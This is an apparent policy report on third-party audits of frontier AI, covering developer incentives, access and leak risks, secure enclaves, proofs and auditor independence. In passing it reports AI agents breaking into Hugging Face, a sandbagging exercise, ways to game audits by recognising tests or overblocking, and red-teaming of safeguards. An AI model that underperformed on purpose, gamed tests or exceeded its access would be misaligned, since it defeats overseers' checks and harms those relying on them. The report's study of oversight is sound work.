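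All of these accounts come from the company that the outsiders tested. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the British institute. The institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a single method that beat all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. But OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the institute's access and expertise, so the number of reports may overstate the danger the repairs removed.

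Auditors' findings are most useful to the developer while it can still act on them easily. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. Anthropic gave the US and UK government institutes access at several stages of development and changed its defences in response to their findings, according to its post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In 2026 it nevertheless kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute until after release. A later review can still find problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes, but too late for the developer to strengthen the safeguards before launch.

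### Winning trust

Customers discount what a developer says about its own product, so a developer with a good model has a reason to pay for an independent opinion. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries, because many buyers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each doing their own. In the persuasion model, this gain goes to developers that the audience doesn't yet trust.

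Audits could also help developers, and the businesses that build products on their models, get insurance. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI because they know too little to price it, and audits could give them the data they need. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. The public would gain too if premiums rose with the risk, since developers would then save money by making their models safer.

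The evidence for these commercial gains is mostly expectation and analogy. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who expected regulation and market forces to drive demand for checks on AI. *Going pro?* recommends showing clients how such checks help with revenue and market adoption, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Brundage and colleagues point to consumer goods, where manufacturers pay for safety certificates if buyers avoid products without them. AI buyers may be less demanding. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl suggests that some would welcome a developer that did the minimum, because the developer could concentrate on features and other people would bear part of the risk.

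A careful developer has an interest in seeing its competitors audited too, because its own audit can't protect it from the effects of a rival's accident. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back the whole industry, including safer plants.

Deeper access increases trust only if people can tell a deep audit from a shallow one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this distinction. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Without such labels, customers may be as impressed by a week of black-box testing as by months inside the company, and the developer would have little commercial reason to offer deeper access.

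### Protection in court and in politics

If a model causes harm, a court may ask whether the developer took reasonable care. Nobody yet knows exactly what that means for frontier AI. An audit done beforehand gives the developer, or a business that used its model, evidence that it followed recognised practice. A deep audit is better evidence than a shallow one, but it is also riskier for the developer, because someone suing could use the report to show that the developer ignored a flaw it had been told about.

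Some proposals would let developers use this evidence to protect themselves from lawsuits. Scholl criticises one from Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. The government would set safety goals and license private organisations to certify developers, and developers that took part would get partial protection from lawsuits. A developer would benefit from a certificate whether or not its model was safe. Scholl expects the certifiers to compete on speed and cost while doing no more than the government required.

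Voluntary access also gives developers an answer to calls for binding rules. Roughly three in four Californians surveyed in spring 2026 said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic can point to the outside testing it lists on its *Voluntary commitments* page, and the White House accord leaves developers to arrange their own audits. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", as CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports.

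None of this proves that developers let auditors in to avoid regulation. If that was their aim, they have only partly succeeded, since California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The public loses if voluntary audits prevent a law that would have required stronger ones.

### Shaping the standards

A developer that opens up to auditors early helps decide what counts as normal. Brundage and colleagues describe early habits of access and disclosure as "soft law", because they affect what regulators can realistically demand later. This has already happened on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues, for example, tied their lower Access Levels to what developers had already done.

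The developer also gets to teach the people who write the guidance. CAISI and the British institute are working towards best practices and standards for measuring AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). OpenAI says that hands-on experience of its systems helps governments with this. Companies can also share their methods directly. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a plan to share the company's approach to detecting dangerous nuclear questions, developed with a US government agency, as a "blueprint" for other developers.

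Everyone can gain from this. Regulators who have never seen a frontier system from the inside may write rules that don't fit it, and a safeguard that works at one company may work at others. But a developer has a reason to favour standards it already meets, because they cost it nothing and may cost its rivals a lot. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to a plan for industry executives to help design the government's review of their own models, arguing that the review would not be independent.

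The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to give auditors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect secrets such as training data and weights. This rule makes sense for security, but an auditor looking for a flaw that nobody suspects can't say in advance what information is necessary. If regulators adopted the rule, the developer would therefore probably end up deciding what the auditor needs.

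### What the developers' industry body thinks audits are for

The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The auditor may repeat a test, ask whether it measures the right thing, or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. For example, a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon might actually measure general knowledge of microbiology. Confirmation mainly helps the audience decide whether to believe the developer's claims, but the developer also benefits if the auditor catches a mistake. If the auditor only reads documents, neither the audience nor the developer learns whether the safeguards work in practice.

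In a robustness assessment, the auditor applies its own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards. This typically requires more hands-on access than confirmation. The developer gets a list of weaknesses, and the audience gets a second opinion if the auditor can publish it. When a government institute does the testing, part of the audience sees the results directly. The UK AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to inform governments and help the companies improve their security.

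Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use. The developer is the main user of the result, and the audience may never see it. This is a good reason to hire an expert, but it is not a check on the developer. If a system card mentions only that outside experts took part, readers can't tell whether those experts were checking the company's claims or helping produce them.

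### Safety or reputation?

Critics suspect that developers want auditors mainly for appearances. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior.

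*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that auditors depend on the companies for access and "de facto help with their PR". Its author, who works with the campaign group ControlAI, knows of no case in which an outside audit forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

A developer that fixes a real flaw protects the public, whatever its motives. ChatGPT Agent users were safer once OpenAI acted on CAISI's findings, even if OpenAI also benefited from the publicity. One commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that auditors make future laws easier to pass, because a legislature would only have to make an existing practice compulsory.

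Both sides can be right, because they have different decisions in mind. A developer may readily fix a flaw that takes a day to repair and still ignore a finding that would mean cancelling a launch. The OpenAI cases show that auditors can prompt repairs, but they don't show what the company would do if an auditor advised it not to release a model.

To tell whether an audit improves safety or only the developer's image, it helps to ask whether the result changed a decision and whether an outsider can see that it did. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that outside tests can improve a company's own assessment of risk, but make the company accountable to the public only if the auditor can publish the results.

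| Case | Did the result change a decision? | Can an outsider see that it did? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent | Yes, OpenAI fixed two flaws | Largely, since OpenAI described the fix and NIST endorsed the account |
| The British institute's tests of biological safeguards | Yes, OpenAI repaired several defences | In outline, but not finding by finding |
| The outside review of gpt-oss | Yes, OpenAI changed its test procedure | Yes, OpenAI published which advice it took and why it rejected the rest |
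| A bare statement that outsiders tested a model | Unknown | No |

An audit that changes a decision in secret still makes the public safer, but it gives nobody a reason to trust the developer more. The gpt-oss review did best on trust because readers could see the advice that OpenAI turned down. Usually the developer can choose what to reveal. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that require auditors to get its written approval before they publish, which the company says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. A developer with that power could publicise only the advice it followed.

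An audit that finds nothing wrong doesn't change any decision, so it doesn't show whether the developer would have acted on a bad result. The developer can commit to acting by announcing before the audit which results would make it delay or restrict the release. If the auditor is free to publish what it finds, outsiders can check whether the developer kept its word. A developer that wanted only publicity would be less likely to make this promise, because keeping it could mean holding back a release.

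## What can leak, in either direction, and how can it be contained?

Each outsider with access to a model gives a thief another way to reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A few members of a private online forum gained access the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed the model's online address from information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Anthropic said it had no indication that they had reached its own systems, and later revoked the access.

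As far as anyone has reported, the group could only use the model. Even black-box access can therefore leak, and deeper access exposes more.

### What the developer can lose

Anyone who can query a model can train another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way. An auditor with generous query limits could do the same, and so could anyone who stole the auditor's password. Auditors may also have a version of the model without safety training, which would be more useful to a criminal than the public version.

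Researchers have used word probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's hidden layers. With activations and gradients, an attacker may be able to recover some of the weights, according to Charnock and colleagues. A thief who copies all the weights gets a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and can run it without the developer's filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But after Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, someone posted them on a file-sharing network.

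Outside-the-box access carries other risks. A rival that learns the training methods can build a similar model without stealing anything. The training data may contain personal information that the developer has no right to pass on. A description of the safeguards can help someone get past them.

Auditors also remember what they learn, and may later work for a rival of the developer they audited. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A stricter contract could ban auditors from working with rivals for a time. But there are so few qualified auditors that long bans would leave developers with hardly anyone to hire and auditors with little income.

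### Ranking the risks

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) made the first detailed attempt to match kinds of access to these dangers. They work at or with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including auditors, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts.

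The resulting matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives the high ratings and the rating for model theft.

| Kind of access | Rated high for | Theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Getting past safeguards | Medium |
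| Reading weights and activations | Theft, accidental exposure | High |
| Changing weights, activations or safety controls | Tampering, getting past safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the audit | Medium |
| Settings and standing instructions | Nothing | Not rated |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities, accidental exposure | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Not rated |
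| Tools and connections to other systems | Access that outlasts the audit | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the audit | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, and that queries and test results are the least dangerous overall. Yet permission to retrain the models helped the audit team most in the sandbagging game. An auditor can fine-tune a separate copy in a sealed environment, and the developer can delete it afterwards, so nobody can use this access to tamper with the model that customers use. The remaining danger is that the altered copy escapes, which the developer can reduce by keeping it on its own servers.

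The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, but not how likely an auditor is to become an attacker or let one in. Most of the study's real examples also come from settings other than audits. The matrix is therefore a good guide to which protections an audit needs, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

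Some of the protections that the study recommends, such as passwords that expire automatically and physical security keys, are inexpensive and put very little burden on the auditor. Others, such as having the developer log every session and review the auditor's queries for suspicious patterns, also let the developer learn what the auditor is testing.

### The auditor has secrets too

Suppose an auditor has 500 private questions and a model can answer 60 per cent of them. If 100 of the questions leak into the training data and the next version learns those answers, its score rises to 68 per cent with no gain in skill. If the test is for dangerous knowledge, the developer might instead train the model to refuse the leaked questions, which would make it look safer than it is.

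Test questions can leak into training by accident, because developers may train models on logs of past conversations. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. After a leak, the auditor has to write new questions, and the audience relies on a score that means less than it seems to. The leak helps a developer that wants a good score but hurts one that wants to find its model's flaws.

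Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other, with M for the developer (the model's owner) and E for the auditor (the evaluator). There is a mutual privacy problem when

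P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. An auditor may need the model's activations, while the developer needs to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed tests. The simplest way to check this is to watch the auditor work, but that reveals the tests.

Knowing how an audit is scored can be enough for a developer to game it. If the auditor counts only how many harmful requests a filter stops, the developer can make the filter block nearly every request. Bucknall and colleagues note that the software in the diesel emissions scandal recognised official tests from signs, such as the position of the steering wheel, that closely matched the test procedure. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and controls the model throughout.

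Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but an auditor may have no way to verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore evaluated OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Keeping auditors' methods secret from the developer also has drawbacks. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could achieve much of this by giving auditors more information about the model. The auditors might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent. The objection that nobody can check the quality of a secret test is harder to answer. A developer could lose a sale over a badly written question that it never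 saw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an official body to accredit auditors, and auditors could also publish questions they no longer use.

Developers currently usually get the terms they want, because they can walk away from a voluntary audit and the auditor has little to bargain with. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could reverse this imbalance and force developers to put their models' security at risk.

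### Working on the developer's premises or servers

The simplest protection for the developer is to have auditors work in its offices, on its machines and under supervision. The weights and documents never leave the building. Auditors can question staff and read activations and internal records, but they may not be able to use their own tools, and the developer can see almost everything they do.

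Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site audits to any other kind but call them unfeasible for now. They are thinking mainly of cross-border inspections, which governments might treat as espionage and which no international body has the authority to oversee. Voluntary visits don't face these obstacles. Auditors worked inside OpenAI in 2026 under rules both sides had agreed to, so on-site work is already practical for a few auditors at a time.

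The remote interface that Casper and colleagues describe, which runs the auditor's programs on the developer's servers, offers similar access without the travel. It stops the auditor from simply copying the weights, but someone could still reconstruct part of the model from many detailed results, so the developer also has to limit what each program returns. Existing tools for remote work on a model's internals include NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric. The main drawback for the auditor is again the loss of privacy. In one design that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer has to read and approve every program before it runs.

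A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the auditor's secrets and pass on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the computer's operator from reading its contents. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The chip also uses secret keys installed at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature against certificates from the manufacturer.

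Trask and colleagues used enclaves to build what they call a double-blind evaluation. One side rents the machine but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off. Both sides check the signed fingerprint to confirm the machine is running the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model and the auditor uploads its questions, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code and may black out sensitive parts of its own, as long as the system confirms that those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the recipients they chose.

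In 2026 they tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. The auditing institute AVERI tested it on questions that no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private test. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power, since encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent, according to the chipmaker Nvidia.

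The technology has improved quickly. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. But in the 2026 trial AVERI still had to take some things on trust. It couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and the signature check relied on a Google service. An enclave's guarantee also depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding against the user, and in this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the developer.

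Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. SecurityWeek reports that academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and the memory. With those keys, an attacker can also get around Nvidia's protections. A developer that owns the data centre could easily reach the hardware, which an outside hacker would struggle to do. The Google trial used enclave technology from both Intel and Nvidia. Auditors would be safer if an independent company hosted the machine.

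Enclaves suit fixed lists of questions better than open-ended investigation, since both sides have to approve new code before it runs. The largest models also have to run across many machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried. *Attestable Audits* (2025) avoids the size limit by testing a compressed version of the model, with proof that it came from the original. But compression could add or remove the flaw the auditor is looking for.

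Enclaves could also protect documents and code. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside the enclave examines private material, so the developer doesn't have to show its trade secrets to human auditors. The AI can make mistakes that nobody outside can spot. In the paper's tests, one summary gave the wrong main programming language for a project and overlooked its test suite.

For secrets that need stronger protection, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes purpose-built devices that would hold a model's weights behind a minimal interface.

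### Proofs instead of trust

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chipmaker or a host. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so in principle a developer could run its model on the auditor's questions without seeing them. Tlaie and Farrell judge the method far from ready for modern language models. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden, but it is also much slower than ordinary computing.

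Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to practical use. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. It then answers a question and attaches a proof that the committed model produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights or trusting the auditor. This would prevent the developer from quietly substituting another model during the audit.

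*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how long such proofs take. One system takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 2,048-token text (roughly 1,500 words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions of that length would take about nine days on one graphics processor. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proofs are getting faster, though. A newer system handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the older system, although the measurements aren't directly comparable. Frontier models are generally much larger than either of these models.

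A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, who has to process them to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) limits the damage by having the developer commit to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The auditor still can't safely reuse those texts on the developer's next model. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the parts of the computation that the system covers takes 131 seconds, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

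### When attackers read the report

The published report may help attackers as well as the public, even if both sides protect their secrets well during the audit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a defender and an attacker both hear whatever an informed adviser says in public. The adviser in the paper is an AI system, but an auditor who publishes a report is in a similar position.

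One game has four equally likely situations, and the defender gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The result depends only on which of two actions the defender picks in situations A and B, and only on which of two actions the attacker picks in C and D. Neither player knows the situation unless the adviser reveals it.

| What the adviser publishes | Defender's average in A or B | Defender's average in C or D | Overall |
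|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The situation if it is A or B, otherwise nothing useful | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Full disclosure helps the attacker as much as the defender, so the defender is no better off than if nothing were disclosed. Partial disclosure is better because it leaves out only what the attacker could use. In an audit report, an auditor might similarly tell a hospital which feature to switch off but leave out the exact prompt that defeats a filter.

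Some findings are equally useful to both sides. In another of the paper's games, both players look for a treasure in one of two places, and split it if they both find it. The defender gets 3/4 of the treasure on average if only it knows the location, but 1/2 if the adviser tells everyone, the same as with no advice. The auditor should therefore report such findings to the developer privately, and publish them once the developer has fixed the flaw.

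Selective silence can also backfire. In a third game, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that doesn't know which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. Suppose a well-meaning adviser tells the attacker when the defender is strong and otherwise says nothing. The attacker then leaves strong defenders alone, giving them a payoff of 3, but takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, giving weak defenders a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. A developer that publishes only good audits could likewise show attackers where to strike. It would be safer to decide before the audit which kinds of detail to leave out, and to leave them out whatever the results.

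### A reason or a bargaining position?

Secrecy is a sound reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the weights, control over the model that customers use, or unrestricted copies of personal data. Granting any of these could cause severe, irreversible harm, and the auditor can usually answer its question another way.

The risk of leaks is a much weaker reason to refuse all access to word probabilities, activations or internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues think that interfaces and on-site work can reduce the risks of white-box access, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could plausibly deal with the risk of sharing probabilities. Developers also share sensitive material with other outsiders when it suits them. Mercor, for example, handled data for AI companies before its breach. Each new partner adds some risk, and a small auditor may have poor security, so a developer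 doesn't have to trust everyone. But it can require an auditor to meet a security standard, and perhaps help pay for it.

Some reasons for secrecy have little to do with security. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or obscure which version of a model it is showing auditors because a different one sells better. In both cases, the developer's interest in refusing an audit conflicts with the audience's interest in having one.

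Asking a developer what could leak, how, and what protection would be enough can help distinguish a real concern from a bargaining position. A developer can still fairly say that the technology isn't ready for white-box work in enclaves on the largest models, but that is a poor reason to refuse a private test of a small model, which Google has already allowed. If the developer also refuses supervised work in its own offices on its own machines, there is reason to suspect that it is protecting something other than the weights.

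## Do auditors with deep access stay independent enough to report what they find?

An auditor who works in the developer's offices may find more, but the public only learns about it if the auditor then reports it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, combined the two steps. She defined the quality of a financial audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting and reports it. According to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, this is one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality. It also works for AI audits:

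audit quality = P(auditor finds a flaw) × P(auditor reports a flaw it has found)

Suppose an auditor with shallow access has a 0.3 chance of finding a serious flaw and a 0.9 chance of reporting a flaw it has found. Audit quality, the chance that it both finds and reports the flaw, is then 0.27. Deeper access doubles the chance of finding the flaw to 0.6, but the terms of that access cut the chance of reporting it to 0.4. Audit quality falls to 0.24, so the audience hears about slightly fewer flaws. Doubling the chance of finding a flaw helps the audience only if the chance of reporting it stays above 0.45, half the original 0.9.

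The developer does much better. If the auditor tells the developer everything, it now hears about 60 per cent of serious flaws instead of 30. The public still gains when the developer repairs flaws, but it never hears about most of them.

DeAngelo's definition uses the market's estimate of these chances, which may be wrong. An audience that knows about the deeper access but not its terms will trust a clean report too much, like the hospital in the earlier example.

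The average chance that an auditor reports a flaw can also mislead, because an auditor that publishes every minor flaw and suppresses every serious one could still have a high average.

### Access that the developer can withdraw

DeAngelo argued that large accounting firms are more trustworthy than small ones, because a firm with many clients has more to lose if people discover that it covered up for one of them. AI auditors have very few developers to work with. METR names five that it has piloted risk assessments with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Losing one would be hard on an auditor in this position. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

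In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is unusually frank about how the need for good working relationships with four developers affected both the design and the reporting of its pilot assessment. METR let companies drop out without public notice and rarely contested their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

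Omitting the claims may have mattered little, since METR says they were weak and not very relevant. The lack of comparisons probably matters more, because a customer or insurer choosing between developers needs to know which is safer.

The same pressure arose after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out. But according to Reuters, METR and Redwood also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

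An auditor can defend this kind of restraint as being in the public interest, because cutting a sentence from a report today may secure an investigation next year that finds something much worse. But the same argument will apply next year, so the auditor may never decide that publishing is worth the risk.

### Negotiations over what auditors may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers host embedded auditors, outsiders who work in the company's offices and systems for weeks or months. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that auditors should have "editorial independence".

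Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for strict control over what auditors could publish, to protect their trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some auditors seemed to have shifted.

Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said auditors it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new auditors. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said auditors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

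These replies leave much of the account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some auditors, and OpenAI confirmed that it would make redactions. But the sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, and the companies may have been stating opening positions they expected to soften. Later in October, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept one over narrower reviews by SecureBio and others, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

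Anthropic's rule for newcomers makes sense for the company, which doesn't yet know whether it can trust them with secrets. But the rule gives new auditors who hope to earn the right to publish freely a reason to make their first reports agreeable.

The companies also discussed having employees watch embedded auditors at work, and barring auditors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make those auditors dependent on a single company, and by DeAngelo's reasoning, auditors in that position are the least likely to report what they find.

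The auditors had published their own demands in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Deep access also depends on what employees are willing to tell the auditor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

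Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. A letter from the three researchers says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

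OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside auditor (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

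OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company could reasonably dismiss an employee who did leak secrets, and an auditor's presence shouldn't give staff immunity.

The dismissals could affect audits regardless of who is right about them, because the remaining staff have to guess what is safe to say. CNBC reports that Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If their fear is widespread, auditors at OpenAI will find less, even if they are free to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors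 mainly need access to people.

OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. In many cases it can approve each member of the auditor's team and choose which staff the auditors speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An employee the company picks for an interview can be sure that the conversation is allowed, but may not be the one who knows about a problem.

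### Who pays, and where the staff come from

Most of the small groups that audit frontier models are nonprofits. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, along with support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months.

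METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, listed this as an example of how METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives" (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). At the time, METR was also open to donations from employees of AI companies, within limits, but it has since ruled them out. Several of METR's donors are linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into studying the risks of AI. If these donors' views influenced METR at all, they would more likely lead it to raise false alarms than to stay silent about real problems.

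Other auditors have closer commercial ties to the industry. Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded auditor. Goodfire, one of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars, and Goodfire turned it down. An auditor hoping for such an offer would have a reason to please the developer, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it has other priorities.

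Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn of less visible ties between auditors and developers. An auditor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and one who hopes to work there later may avoid offending it. They cite research in which such incentives biased financial auditors' findings in favour of management. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

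Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR employs others who have worked at those companies or at Anthropic. People with this background know where a developer keeps its records and which official explanations to doubt, so they probably uncover more, but they may also find it harder to criticise former colleagues in public. An auditor could avoid most of the financial conflict of interest by making such staff sell their shares or keeping them off audits of their old employer. But a small auditor that barred every former employee of the company it was auditing might have nobody left who understood the systems.

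### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has measured how much these ties change what AI auditors report. The best evidence on the general problem comes from an experiment on factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

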